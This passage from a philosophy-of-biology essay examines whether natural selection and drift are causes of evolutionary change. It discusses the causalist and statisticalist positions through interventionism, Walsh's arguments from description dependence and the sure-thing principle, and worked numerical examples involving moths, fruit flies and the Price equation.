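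Still, biologists who say that drift or selection dominates are describing a real difference. Without any advantage, the copy's chance of success would be 0.05% in the larger population and 0.5% in the smaller one. The advantage makes success about four times as likely in the larger population but only about 1.2 times as likely in the smaller one. "Drift dominates" is reasonable shorthand for the second situation, and Brandon and Leonore Fleming defended comparisons of this kind in 2014. But these comparisons measure how much an advantage changes the probabilities, not how much of a particular population's outcome was due to drift and how much to selection.

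Selection and drift can both be causes of a population's change even if neither has a definite share in it. A spark that starts a fire in a dry barn causes the fire, though no definite share of the fire is due to the spark.

Matthen and Ariew's own discussion of eyesight supports the same conclusion. They accept that good eyesight might cause animals to live longer with a certain probability, but deny that there is generally a fact about how many years it added to one animal's life. If a cause had to have a definite share in each outcome, good eyesight couldn't be a cause of long life either.

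Causalists don't have to treat selection and drift as separate processes. Clatterbuck, Sober and Lewontin call them two facets of a single process of evolution. The table fits this description, since the same 20 draws give A both its expected share and the spread around it. But A's advantage and the number of copies can each change while the other stays the same. Either change affects what the population is likely to do, which is the main reason to count selection and drift as two causes even if there is only one process.

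## Whether intervening on selection changes a population

Population size was counted as a cause because changing it would change what a population is likely to do. James Woodward built a theory of causation, interventionism, on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). According to this theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or at least the probability of some value of Y.

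An intervention on X must affect Y only through X. Suppose we want to know whether soot on bark makes dark moths more common, so we wash the sooty trees with detergent. If the detergent also poisons dark caterpillars, the dark form may decline for that reason, and washing the trees is not a proper intervention on the soot. An intervention only has to be possible in principle, since the Moon causes tides even though nobody can move it.

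In *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, an early reply to the statisticalists, Reisman and Forber (2005) argue that A is a cause of B if changing A in a controlled way systematically changes B. Biologists can change selection and drift in a controlled way, and populations respond systematically, so Reisman and Forber conclude that both are causes. This test suits causalists because selection can pass it without being a force or having a definite share in any outcome.

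### Twenty founders or four thousand

Reisman and Forber's main example is an experiment that the geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published in 1957. They used fruit flies whose third chromosome came in two forms, AR and PP, which differ in how their genes are arranged. In each of twenty populations, PP started at a frequency of 50%. Ten populations began with 4,000 flies each and the other ten with 20 each. The small populations soon grew to the size of the large ones, so the lasting difference between the groups was the number of founders.

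About a year and a half later, PP had become rarer in all twenty populations. Its share ranged from about 20% to 35% in those with 4,000 founders and from about 16% to 47% in those with 20. Starting with fewer founders led to a much wider spread of results.

Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky attributed this to the flies' other genes. Suppose 1% of the copies of some other gene in the source population are an unusual version that affects fitness. Twenty flies carry 40 copies, and the chance that none is the unusual version is about 67%. Otherwise, the version starts at a frequency of 2.5% or more. Four thousand flies carry 8,000 copies, so they are almost certain to include the version at a frequency close to 1%. Populations with few founders therefore begin with different sets of genes, and selection changes them in different ways.

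The experimenters changed a feature of the population, the number of founders, without tracking individual flies, and the outcomes changed. The number of founders affected how widely the ten populations scattered, which is a property of the whole set rather than of any one population. But a wider scatter means that each population with 20 founders was more likely to end up far from the average, and Woodward's test allows for effects on probabilities.

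The experiment is better evidence about drift than about selection, since selection acted on both groups and the experimenters did not try to vary it. Reisman and Forber again defended the claim that drift is a cause in *Can there be stochastic evolutionary causes?* (2007), against two objections that an interventionist might still raise. To apply the test to selection, we need to change how well one type does compared with another.

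The hypothetical moth population from earlier had 100 dark moths and 900 pale ones on sooty trees. The table gives the expected share of dark moths in the next generation after various changes to the woodland.

| Change to the wood | Young per dark moth | Young per pale moth | Expected dark share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 14.3% |
| Clean the bark | 2 | 3 | 6.9% |
| Remove the birds | 3 | 3 | 10.0% |
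| Remove the birds and introduce a disease that dark moths resist | 3 | 2 | 14.3% |
| Double every moth's breeding success | 6 | 4 | 14.3% |

Cleaning the bark or removing the birds changes the difference in fitness between the forms, and the dark form's expected share changes with it. In the fourth row, the difference has a new source but is the same size as at the start, and the expected share is also the same. In the last row, the moths leave more young, but the ratio between the forms is still 3 to 2, so the expected share is again the same. The share depends on the dark form's relative fitness, regardless of whether birds or a disease are responsible. Causalists would expect this if variation in fitness is the cause.

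### Populations or individuals

Passing the test doesn't settle whether the cause belongs to the population or to its members. Millstein argued in 2006 that selection is a population-level process that starts with variation among members and leads to differences in their reproductive success. Bouchard and Rosenberg place the causes in individuals. On their view, each organism's fitness is a cause, and only the effects, such as a change in frequency, belong to the population.

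Frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is, supports Millstein's view. Birds may learn to look for whichever form of moth they meet most often. Suppose a moth's chance of surviving the day is 90% if its colour makes up a fifth of the population, and 60% if its colour makes up four-fifths. In a population with 20 dark moths and 80 pale ones, 18 dark and 48 pale moths survive on average, and the dark share rises to 27%. If someone first replaces 60 of the pale moths with dark ones, each of the original dark moths has only a 60% chance of surviving, even though only the mix of colours around them has changed.

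Hazelwood (2023), in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, gives a similar case. A caterpillar will grow into a harmless butterfly with the markings of its poisonous neighbours, and predators that have tried the neighbours will probably leave it alone. If someone alters the genes of all the other caterpillars so that they never become poisonous, the mimic loses its protection, although its own genes have not changed.

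Bouchard and Rosenberg could correctly reply that the neighbours are just part of the mimic's environment, and that each predator learns from the particular butterflies it eats. But the composition of the population is also a cause, because changing it changes the mimic's prospects, which is all that Woodward's test requires. Reisman and Forber deny that all causal relationships are found at one privileged level.

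Another objection to placing selection in individuals is that an organism can be fitter only in comparison with another. Hazelwood, following Millstein and Sober, compares selection in one individual to winning a race with no other runners. Winning does require other runners, but a runner's speed helps cause her finishing time whether or not anyone runs beside her. Someone who thinks the causes are individual can say that each organism's capacities affect how many young it leaves, and that we learn which organisms did better by comparing them. They would have to add that in frequency-dependent cases, the effect of those capacities on reproduction depends on the other organisms in the population.

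Bourrat (2018), in *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution*, objects to Reisman and Forber's use of the fruit flies. He accepts that they found a relationship between the number of founders and the spread of results, but thinks causes at the level of individuals explain the results better. In a small group of founders, the AR chromosomes may by luck have better companion genes than the PP chromosomes do. He prefers this explanation because of another of Woodward's ideas, invariance. A relationship is more invariant if it continues to hold when background conditions change. If all the flies in the source population had the same companion genes, 20 founders would bring the same companions as 4,000. One reason for the wider spread would disappear, but a given set of companion genes would still have the same effect on a given fly.

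Bourrat is probably right that his explanation would hold in more circumstances, but a less invariant relationship can still be causal. Flipping a switch turns on a lamp only while the wiring is intact, yet the flip still causes the lamp to light. His argument concerns which explanation is better. It doesn't support the statisticalists, since he too regards selection and drift as causes.

Stuart Glennan suggested in 2009 that the two camps have different causal relations in mind. A fact about a population can be causally relevant to an outcome if the outcome depends on it. But Glennan thinks only individual organisms produce outcomes, by living, reproducing and dying. Millstein answered that selection in a population also produces outcomes. The intervention test measures only relevance, so it can't settle this disagreement. Most causalists need only relevance for their position, though, and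 Glennan grants them that.

### A third thing called selection

Matthen and Ariew replied to Reisman and Forber in 2009 that limiting the number of founders changes the size of a population, and breeding moths with better camouflage changes the variation in a trait. They argued that neither intervention changes a third thing, called drift or selection, that stands between these conditions and the result.

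Statisticalists grant, as Ariew and colleagues report, that differences in traits such as camouflage often cause evolutionary change, and that Woodward's test can show this. But they deny that selection is a further cause. To show that it is, they argue, one would have to change selection while keeping everything else fixed, including the heritable variation in fitness. Woodward requires causes to be modular, meaning that one can change each without changing the others, and they say selection fails this requirement.

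If someone could abolish selection in the sooty wood without changing the birds, the bark or the moths' colours, the birds would still find pale moths more easily. Dark moths would still leave three young for every two that pale moths leave, and the expected share would still be 14.3%. On this view, then, selection is not a separate thing that could be removed. Matthen and Ariew conclude that causalists have reified selection, treating an abstraction as a thing that acts.

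This is a good argument against anyone who believes in a third thing, but a causalist doesn't have to believe in one. A farmer who wonders whether a drought ruined her wheat doesn't imagine the drought gone while rain stays scarce, because the drought is the shortage of rain. If selection is the variation in fitness, or includes it, then holding that variation fixed means holding the supposed cause fixed, and no cause makes a difference while it is held fixed. Sober takes roughly this position when he says that variation in trait fitness causes frequencies to change.

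Matthen and Ariew could then reply that the causalist has only renamed something they already accept, since they agree that variation in camouflage is a cause. This is partly right, but variation in camouflage and variation in fitness are different variables. In the fourth row of the table, the moths differ in colour as they did at the start, and colour no longer matters to birds, yet the dark form has the same advantage because it resists a disease. In the third row, the moths also differ in colour, but neither form has an advantage. Knowing the difference in fitness would therefore be more useful for predicting or controlling the dark form's share than knowing the difference in colour.

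Variation in fitness can play this role only if it has the same effect whatever produces it. Suppose, as doctors long assumed, that low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol protects against it. Raising a patient's total cholesterol is then harmful if the extra is low-density and helpful if it is high-density, so an increase in the total has no single effect. Average number of offspring has the same defect, as the example of the early and late breeders showed. A causalist therefore needs a measure of fitness that accounts for timing and anything else that affects growth, at least for the population in question. Where such a measure exists, the difference in fitness is a much better candidate for a cause than total cholesterol is.

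One drawback of identifying selection with variation in fitness is that biologists speak of selection as something that goes on for generations, whereas the variation is only the condition it starts from in each generation. Millstein's view, on which selection is the whole process, fits their usage better. But then the births and deaths are part of selection, and a statisticalist will say that they add up to the new frequencies by arithmetic and don't cause them. This objection isn't decisive, because people say that erosion made a canyon even though the canyon is what is left when the grains of rock have gone. Still, the causalist's case is clearest for the variation, which comes before the births and deaths.

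### What to hold fixed

Larry Shapiro and Sober had already criticized the demand for a separate contribution from selection in "Epiphenomenalism: The Dos and the Don'ts" (2007). An epiphenomenon is an effect that has no effects of its own, at least of some specified kind. Philosophers of mind worry that thoughts might be epiphenomena of the brain, because brain states seem sufficient to produce everything people do. Shapiro and Sober think statisticalists make the same mistake about selection that some of these philosophers make about thoughts.

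They contrast this reasoning with an experiment by the nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann, who cut off the tails of newborn mice and found that their offspring did not have shorter tails. A parent's tail length is therefore an epiphenomenon with respect to inheritance, though it may have other effects. Weismann changed the tails and looked for a difference later, and he didn't try to remove a tail while leaving all its cells in place.

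Removing a tail in that way is impossible, because a tail supervenes on its cells and can't differ unless they do. Demanding that a higher-level property do something beyond what its parts do means asking for the same impossible experiment, in which the parts stay just as they are but the property they make up is absent. Shapiro and Sober think that no answer about what would happen then could mean anything. Heating a gas makes it expand, even though the gas can be hotter only if its molecules are moving differently.

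Their rule for testing whether X causes Y is to change X, hold fixed any common causes of X and Y, and let whatever X consists of change along with it. In the moth case, a wet summer might both narrow the dark form's advantage and bring in pale immigrants. To find the advantage's effect, we should hold the weather fixed but let the moths, birds and trees change, since the advantage consists in facts about them.

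Holding the births and deaths fixed would also be a mistake, but for a different reason. They are steps between the variation in fitness and the new frequencies, not part of the variation itself. Keeping them fixed would be like testing whether striking matches starts fires while keeping everything in the room too cold to burn. Statisticalists say that the births and deaths do all the causing. They are right that nothing affects the frequencies except through births and deaths, but it doesn't follow that nothing earlier is a cause.

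Statisticalists have two replies. Matthen and Ariew's argument about the third thing implies that Weismann's method can't be applied to selection. They say we can't change selection separately from the variation in advantageous traits because the connection between them is mathematical, so no experiment could show whether selection is a cause. Ariew and colleagues add that a test for epiphenomena wouldn't address their main claim, that population models explain without citing causes.

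The first reply assumes that selection is distinct from variation in fitness, which Shapiro and Sober reject. They never proposed to change selection while keeping the variation fixed. The second reply correctly separates two questions but does not settle the one about causes. The two sides no longer disagree about what any experiment would show. Both expect the share of dark moths to fall if the bark is clean, and both can predict what will happen to the flies. But if the link between fitness and frequency is mathematical, it may be wrong to call it causal even if it passes the test.

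### Mathematical truths about causes

Some things pass a simple version of the intervention test without being causes. Ariew and colleagues point out that if we change a man's marital status and nothing else, we change whether he is a bachelor. Yet being unmarried doesn't cause him to be a bachelor, because it is part of what the word means. According to Matthen and Ariew, differences in trait fitness likewise mathematically entail evolution by natural selection.

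Their view has a long history. David Hume held that we can learn what causes what only from experience, never by reasoning alone. If we can work out by reasoning alone that the fitter type will tend to spread, Hume's principle seems to imply that fitness doesn't cause it to spread.

Sober responded in "A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection" (2011) that Hume was only partly right. He argued that we need evidence to know that one event caused or promoted another, where "promoted" means roughly "tended to bring about". But we can sometimes know by reasoning alone that one event *would* promote another. Biologists had to study moths to discover that camouflage promoted the spread of the dark form in Britain. In Fisher's theory of the sex ratio, however, mathematics is enough to show that a surplus of males would promote the spread of a tendency to have daughters if the model's conditions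 hold. Biologists must still check whether any actual population meets those conditions.

In a reply published the same year, Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg objected that not every true statement about what would promote what is causal, and that Sober had not shown his examples to be both causal and knowable by reasoning alone. A doctor in one of Molière's plays explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to make people sleep. We know without experiments that such a power would promote sleep, but only because the description of the cause already mentions the effect. The statement that greater fitness would promote a type's spread seems to be knowable for the same reason.

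Fisher's model is a better example for Sober because a surplus of males is a fact about numbers, not about who will have more grandchildren. Lange and Rosenberg might answer that the causal part is the mating, which the model assumes, and that the rest is arithmetic. It is hard to tell who is right without a better account of what makes a statement causal.

The causalist doesn't have to win this argument, though. Donald Davidson pointed out that whether a causal statement is true depends on the events, while whether we can know it by reasoning alone depends on how we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivial, given that the fire had a cause, but if that cause was a spark, the spark still caused the fire. Similarly, describing a moth's camouflage as "whatever gives it an advantage" can make a claim about its effects sound empty, but it doesn't change what the camouflage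 does.

Woodward's requirement that variables be independently fixable separates the two kinds of case more precisely. Two variables can be cause and effect only if logic, mathematics and the variables' composition allow us to set each to any of its values, whatever value we give the other. "Unmarried" and "bachelor" fail this requirement because no one can make a man unmarried without making him a bachelor. Total and low-density cholesterol also fail it if high-density cholesterol is held fixed.

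The fitnesses of the two moth types and the *expected* share of dark moths can't be fixed independently either. With 100 dark moths among 1,000 and fitnesses of 3 and 2, no intervention could make the expected share anything but 14.3%, as long as the formula's conditions hold. Matthen and Ariew are right that this link is mathematical. But the *actual* share next year is a different variable. After the moths had bred, a person or a storm could remove dark offspring until the actual share was only 5%, while the fitnesses stayed at 3 and 2. The fitnesses and the actual share can therefore be fixed independently, and changing the fitnesses changes the probabilities of different actual shares. By Woodward's standards, that link can be causal.

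A statisticalist might object that this makes fitness a cause only by treating a probability as a real feature of the moths. It does, and someone who takes trait fitness to be only a statistic won't accept that. But the objection then depends on whether those probabilities are real features, and no longer on the fact that population models contain mathematics.

### Selection and niche construction

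If selection is a cause, we should also be able to ask what causes it. Some biologists and philosophers who want to extend the standard theory of evolution into an "extended evolutionary synthesis" say that organisms themselves partly cause it. Through niche construction, organisms change the environment that they and their descendants live in. Beavers, for example, build dams, and the resulting ponds affect which beavers do well. The biologist Kevin Lala and his colleagues describe selection and niche construction as reciprocal causes, each affecting the other.

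Hazelwood argues that this can't be right if selection is an emergent process. By "emergent" he means that it depends at every moment on what individuals are doing but still has a causal role of its own. For example, a population might go from one green beetle for every two purple ones to one for every three. Many different combinations of births and deaths could produce this change, and laws about frequencies apply to the population but not to any one beetle. Pence defends a view of this kind, on which individuals that make up a population of the right sort thereby make up a process of selection.

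Hazelwood sees a dilemma here. Suppose first that selection is emergent. Then what individual organisms do, including building dams, is part of selection, and a part doesn't cause the whole it belongs to. A gas would have been hotter if its molecules had been moving faster on average, but their average energy constitutes the temperature rather than causing it. For the same reason, Hazelwood says, selection can depend on niche construction without being an effect of it.

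An interventionist might still argue that niche construction causes selection, but Hazelwood replies that the two cannot be fixed independently. In Hazelwood's example, three types of organism, A, B and C, are equally fit until an A alters the environment, after which As are fitter than Bs, and Bs fitter than Cs. Later all the Cs have died, and two-thirds of the population are As. Stopping the first A from altering the environment would have prevented all this, which seems to show that niche construction caused selection. On Hazelwood's view, however, changing whether an organism is a niche constructor already changes the variation in fitness, because fitness is a disposition that depends on what the organism is likely to do.

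He argues that it also doesn't help if a whole population does the constructing. Robert Brandon suggested coal mining to him as an example, since no individual miner is responsible for the polluted air. He replies that if some people withstand coal dust better than others, the difference in fitness still consists in how they interact with the dust, so mining makes up part of the selection and doesn't cause it.

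Suppose instead that selection is not emergent. One option is statisticalism, on which selection isn't a cause of niche construction or of anything else. Walsh accepts this consequence. He gives organisms an active part in evolution but rejects reciprocal causation between them and selection because, in his words, "It is 'proximate' causes all the way down". The other option is to say, with Bouchard and Rosenberg, that selection is a causal process among individuals. Hazelwood dismisses this with the argument about the race. His dismissal is too quick if an organism's own capacities can be causes even though "fitter" is a comparison. Someone who thinks they can be causes can escape the second half of his dilemma.

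His example of the gas also shows a weakness in the first half. The average energy of the molecules doesn't cause the temperature, but lighting a stove under the gas does, because it changes how the molecules move and so everything that their motion makes up. A dam seems more like the stove. Beavers build it in one year, and for many years afterwards the pond affects which beavers survive, including some that had no part in the building. The builders' work is not part of what the later beavers' fitness consists in, although the pond is. The building and the pond are also independently fixable, since people could drain the pond after the beavers had finished, or dig one where no beaver had built anything.

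Hazelwood's argument holds when building happens at the same time as the selection it belongs to. It is much less convincing when there is a delay, as in the account by Lala and his colleagues, who say that one process affects the other and is "subsequently" affected by it. Hazelwood accepts that building a dam can cause a later change in trait frequencies, but he attributes this to the dam's being part of selection. Lala would say that the dam caused selection to change, which is the more natural description for beavers born long after the dam was built.

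## Whether selection depends on how a population is described

If beavers can cause selection by building dams, there must be a fact about whether selection is occurring. Denis Walsh thinks there is no such fact until someone chooses how to describe the population, and he concludes that selection is not a cause.

He needs an argument of this kind because he has conceded a lot. In *The Pomp of Superfluous Causes* (2007), Walsh accepted that differences in fitness and the size of a population appear to pass most of the usual tests for causes, including the intervention test. His argument that they are nevertheless not causes goes as follows:

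1. If one thing causes another, it does so however anyone describes them.
2. Whether a population is undergoing selection, drift or both depends on how someone describes it.
3. Therefore, selection and drift are not causes.

The first premise is plausible. If a spark caused a fire, and the spark was the first thing the watchman saw that evening, then the first thing the watchman saw that evening caused the fire. Most of the dispute is about whether the second premise is true, and in what sense.

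### Warm years and cool years

Walsh and colleagues imagine a population that starts with ten asexual organisms of type H and ten of type T. Each organism reproduces once, at the same time as the others, and then dies. In a warm year, each H leaves six offspring and each T leaves four. In a cool year, these numbers are reversed. Of the next eight years, six are warm and two are cool.

A warm year multiplies the ratio of H to T by 6/4, or 1.5, and a cool year divides it by 1.5. Six warm years and two cool ones, in any order, therefore multiply it by 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. This raises H from 50% of the population to 5.06 / 6.06, or about 84%. Four warm years and four cool ones would have left H at 50%.

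| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | warm | warm | warm | cool | warm | warm | cool | warm |
| Share of H | 60% | 69% | 77% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 77% | 84% |

(The published table gives 88% for year 7, which would be right if that year had been warm.)

One model of this population uses the average number of offspring over the eight years, which is 5.5 for H and 4.5 for T. It predicts that H will reach 83%, so almost all of the rise counts as selection rather than drift. Another model assumes that warm and cool years are equally common in the long run. Both types then average five offspring, so the model predicts no change, and the rise counts as drift due to an unusual run of weather. Under this assumption, the chance of at least six warm years in eight is about 14%.

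Walsh and colleagues think both models are correct. The selection model shows what this population has in common with others in which one type is fitter, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the next fifty years. The drift model shows that the eight years were unusual. They argue that a causalist must either contradict herself, by saying that selection both did and did not cause the rise, or arbitrarily reject one of the models and lose its explanation. Statisticalists can accept both models because the same population can have several statistical descriptions.

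But the models don't contradict each other, because one gives the average fitnesses for these eight years and the other gives the long-run averages. A patient can likewise have a high temperature this week and a normal average for the year. Both models follow from a fuller one, in which H does better in warm years, T does better in cool years, and the weather varies at random. The fuller model implies that the weather favoured H in six years and T in two, and that most of the years were warm by luck. None of this depends on how anyone describes the population. If someone had cooled the habitat in two of the warm years, H would have ended at 50%, so by Woodward's test the heat was a cause of H's spread.

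The fuller model also makes better predictions. Walsh and colleagues say that the equal-fitness model should do better over extended periods than it did over these eight years. It correctly predicts the average over all possible runs of weather, but any one population is likely to stray further from 50% as time passes. The proportion of warm years tends towards a half, but the difference between the numbers of warm and cool years tends to grow, and the ratio of H to T depends on that difference. After 100 years, there is about a 48% chance that one type makes up more than 95% of the population, which can't be worked out from the equal long-run fitnesses alone.

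Whether the eight-year rise counts as selection or drift depends on how we define selection. On Millstein's definition it is selection with an improbable result, because the organisms' response to temperature affected their reproduction every year. If we define selection by the fitnesses in a model, as Walsh and colleagues do, the answer depends on the model. Their second premise is then true, but only because of how they define selection. A causalist can say that differences in fitness caused the change in each of the eight years, whatever we call the total change.

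Walsh and colleagues' reasoning would also count against organism fitness, which they accept as a cause. They say that an organism's fitness, unlike a trait's, doesn't depend on the model, and that if two models give the same organisms incompatible fitnesses, at least one will fail when tested. But an H organism's expected number of offspring is six given that the year is warm, and five if the weather could still go either way. Both numbers are correct. They might reply that the actual weather makes six the right answer in a warm year. But then six is also the right answer for the trait, and the trait's fitness no longer depends on the model either.

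### Choosing which organisms to count

A description of a population also has to specify which organisms belong to it. Suppose a sooty wood and a clean wood each have 100 dark moths and 100 pale ones. In the sooty wood, dark moths leave three young each and pale moths leave two, so the dark share rises to 60%. In the clean wood the numbers are reversed, and the dark share falls to 40%. If we treat the two woods as one population, each form leaves 500 young and the dark share stays at 50%. Selection favours a different form in each wood, but the two forms have the same overall fitness in the combined population.

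Abrams (2013), in *Populations and pigeons*, accepts that conclusions about whether selection is occurring should depend on how we describe a population. He thinks biologists have a lot of freedom in choosing a description, and cites research on recent human evolution as an example. But he denies that this prevents selection from being a cause, because different descriptions can capture different causal relations involving the same population. Walsh and colleagues cite him as a causalist who would reject one of the two models of H and T as false, but on his view a causalist doesn't have to reject either.

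Causes outside biology work in the same way. A drug might help men, harm women and make no difference on average in a mixed group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* concludes that we don't need to find a privileged group that shows the drug's true effect, because average effects really differ between populations. Walsh and colleagues allow that one causal system can have several descriptions, as long as they are consistent. Statements about selection in the two woods are consistent once we say which wood we mean, and so are the two models of H and T once we say which years they cover. Abrams can therefore accept that descriptions matter and still deny that Walsh's conclusion follows.

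### Ten runs of ten tosses

In his 2007 paper, Walsh compared a population to 100 tosses of a fair coin, which we can also describe as ten runs of ten. The standard deviation of the share of heads is 5 percentage points for 100 tosses and about 16 points for ten. If the runs contain 7, 3, 6, 4, 2, 8, 5, 5, 6 and 4 heads, they differ from the expected five by 1.4 on average, but the total is exactly the expected 50. Similarly, drift can be strong in every part of a population and weak in the whole. Walsh argues that because the parts together are the whole, a causalist has to say that drift is both strong and not strong in the same population.

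In *Walsh on Causes and Evolution*, Northcott (2010) replies that the strengths needn't match, because the effects of causes don't always add up. He imagines 100 labourers pushing a giant rock for a pharaoh, in ten teams of ten. The total force on the rock is the sum of their pushes. But if the pharaoh likes everyone to push equally hard, his annoyance depends on the variance of the pushes, and the variance across the workforce isn't the sum of the variances within the teams. If everyone in five of the teams pushes with 300 newtons and everyone in the other five with 500, the whole workforce annoys him even though no single team does, because the pushes differ only between teams.

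This shows that a cause can have a different strength in the parts than in the whole, but drift differs in the opposite direction, being strong in the parts and weak in the whole. Northcott says that the variance of the pushes could follow this pattern too, but it can't, because the variance across the whole workforce is never less than the average variance within equal-sized teams. The example works if the pharaoh instead wants the average push to be 400 newtons. Every team then misses the target by 100 newtons, while the workforce as a whole hits it exactly. The pushes cause the pharaoh to be both annoyed by each team and pleased with the whole workforce, without contradiction.

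The coin example is no more puzzling, because the number of heads in ten tosses and the number in a hundred are different effects, and one cause can matter more to the first than to the second. The question of how strong drift is remains incomplete until we say which of these effects we mean. Northcott similarly distinguishes the question of why the errors in short runs are so large from the question of why they tend to cancel out in the total. A causalist can give each question its own answer.

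Northcott also doubts that causation is independent of description. On Woodward's theory and several others, a causal claim involves a comparison, which can depend on how we describe the cause. A moderate dose of a painkiller may shorten a headache compared with no dose but prolong it compared with a strong one. The question of whether the moderate dose shortened the headache has no answer until we choose a comparison, but once we do, the answer doesn't depend on us.

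Causalists who reject this view of causation can make a weaker claim, that causal *explanation* depends on description. Even Davidson accepted this, although he thought causation itself doesn't depend on description. For example, "the first thing the watchman saw" may refer to the cause of a fire, but it doesn't explain the fire. Northcott thinks causalists need only show that selection and drift causally explain evolutionary change. He adds that Walsh can't easily object, because when Walsh argued against Bouchard and Rosenberg, he defended only the independence of population-level explanations, not of population-level causes.

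I would expect many causalists to find this fallback unsatisfying, since a causal explanation presumably has to cite a cause.

 

In these examples they don't need it, because they can name the causes. The number of tosses affects how far the share of heads is likely to differ from a half, and the heat helped H to spread. Northcott asks causalists to give up the comparison with Newtonian forces, which add up by definition. In return, he hopes that statisticalists will accept that population models explain causally, which would spare them from developing a new account of non-causal explanation.

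### The sure-thing principle

In 2010 Walsh based another argument on the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage had proposed as a rule for making decisions. Under this rule, if you would prefer an option knowing that an event will happen, and also knowing that it won't, you should prefer that option when you don't know. In Savage's example, a businessman thinks that buying a property would be a good idea if the Democrat wins an election, and also if the Republican wins, so he should buy it without waiting for the result.

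The principle needs a restriction. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey imagined that buying the property would make the Democrat, whom the businessman dislikes, more likely to win. The businessman might then have good reason not to buy before the election, even though he would buy afterwards whoever won. The computer scientist Judea Pearl therefore proposed a causal version of the principle. In this version, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every part of a population also makes it more likely in the whole, provided that the action doesn't change the share of the population in each part.

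According to a project summary from the Konrad Lorenz Institute, Walsh's argument relies on two claims: that causes obey the sure-thing principle, and that fitness depends on population size as well as on the mean and variance of reproductive output. The second claim comes from an approximation by John Gillespie for organisms whose numbers of offspring vary independently within a generation:

fitness = μ − σ²/N.

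Here μ is the type's mean number of offspring, σ² is the variance, and N is the size of the population. Variance matters because extra offspring also enlarge the population. If ten of 20 offspring are of type A, five more As would raise A's share by 10 points, to 15 / 25, but five fewer would lower it by about 17 points, to 5 / 15. If the gain and the loss are equally likely, A's expected share therefore falls. The fall is smaller in a large population, where chance differences between organisms mostly cancel out.

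Suppose that type A has a slightly higher mean than type B but a much higher variance.

| | Mean | Variance | Fitness when N = 100 | Fitness when N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.008 | 0.960 |
| Type B | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

Type A is fitter than type B in a population of 100, but B is fitter in each of the five groups of 20 that make up the population. Walsh argues that if differences in fitness were causes, B's advantage would make B more likely to spread in every group and therefore, by the sure-thing principle, in the whole population. But A has the advantage in the whole population, so Walsh concludes that differences in fitness are not causes.

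If the groups exist only on paper, both rows of results can be true of the same organisms. When the types start out equally common, Gillespie's approximation implies that A's expected share is about 50.25% in the population of 100 and 49.25% in each group of 20. For example, suppose the As in one group leave 15 offspring and the Bs leave ten, while in another the As leave five and the Bs ten. A's share is 60% in the first group and 33.3% in the second, an average of 46.7%. But A has 20 of the 40 offspring overall, or 50%, because the group in which A was lucky is larger and so counts for more in the total.

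If the groups are real, the division can change what happens. Suppose that each group has room for only 15 of its offspring, and that chance determines which ones survive. On average, nine As survive in the first group and five in the second, so As make up 14 of the 30 survivors, or 46.7%. If all 40 offspring compete for the same 30 places instead, an average of 15 As survive, or 50%.

Otsuka, Turner and colleagues (2011) object in *Why the Causal View of Fitness Survives* that Walsh ignores the biological meaning of population size in Gillespie's model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, population size can be causally relevant to the fitness of a population's organisms. Splitting a population into smaller ones therefore changes a cause, unlike sorting patients by sex to analyse a drug trial, which doesn't change the patients. On this view, one population of 100 and five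 separate populations of 20 are different situations, so the reversal in fitness doesn't show that selection depends on description.

A statisticalist might object that population size affects A's expected share only mathematically. Northcott answers objections of this kind with the example of opening a window in winter. This cools the room because the molecules inside and outside are overwhelmingly likely to mix in a way that lowers its temperature. Opening the window is still a cause of the cooling, even though it works for a statistical reason.

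Otsuka and colleagues also accuse Walsh of confusing ordinary probability with Pearl's causal probability. Northcott, at Sober's suggestion, discusses the evolution of altruism, which shows why the difference matters. Suppose one group has 80 altruists with three offspring each and 20 selfish organisms with an average of 3.5. Another group has 20 altruists with one offspring each and 80 selfish organisms with an average of 1.5. The altruists' share falls from 80% to 77% in the first group and from 20% to 14% in the second, but it rises from 50% to 58% overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole.

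Altruists average 2.6 offspring across the two groups and selfish organisms average 1.9, because most altruists live among other altruists. By ordinary probability, learning that an organism is an altruist should therefore raise our estimate of how many offspring it has. But turning a selfish organism into an altruist without moving it would lower its expected number of offspring by 0.5, leaving aside any benefit it gets from its own altruism. Pearl's principle is about the results of such changes, so a reversal in the averages doesn't violate it. In *Will Simpson’s Paradox and the Sure Thing Principle Resolve the Fitness Wars?*, Takacs (2013) makes a different criticism, that Walsh's argument is decisive only if one conflates conditional probability with logical implication.

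Ramsey goes further in *Much Ado about 'N'othing*. He thinks that only the mean in Gillespie's formula measures fitness, and that the other term just converts growth in numbers into changes in share. The expected number of offspring is 51 for fifty As and 50 for fifty Bs, whether we count them as one population or five. He is right about births, but if each group has a fixed number of places, a smaller share means fewer surviving adults, so group size affects A's numbers too. His reply also better supports the causal role of organisms' fitness, which statisticalists already accept, than that of the trait fitness that predicts changes in share.

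Neither Ramsey's reply nor the point about population size helps with the example of the warm and cool years. That example doesn't involve dividing the population, and its two models assign different fitnesses to the same organisms over the same eight years. Causalists have to answer it by specifying which years each fitness is averaged over, as Abrams's view allows.

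## What the equations of evolution say about causes

Specifying the years removes the conflict between the two models of H and T, but it doesn't show that either model describes causes. Statisticalists point out that some of the best-known equations about evolution are mathematical theorems, which hold whatever the causes are. The most general is the equation George Price published in 1970.

### The Price equation

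Let z be the value of a trait in an organism, w the number of its offspring, and Δz the difference between its offspring's average value and its own. A bar or an E stands for an average over all the parents. From one generation to the next, the average value of the trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄.

The covariance is the average of the product wz minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if organisms with high values of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second term measures how much offspring differ from their parents, counting each parent once per offspring. Biologists often attribute the first term to selection and the second to biased transmission, for example through mutation.

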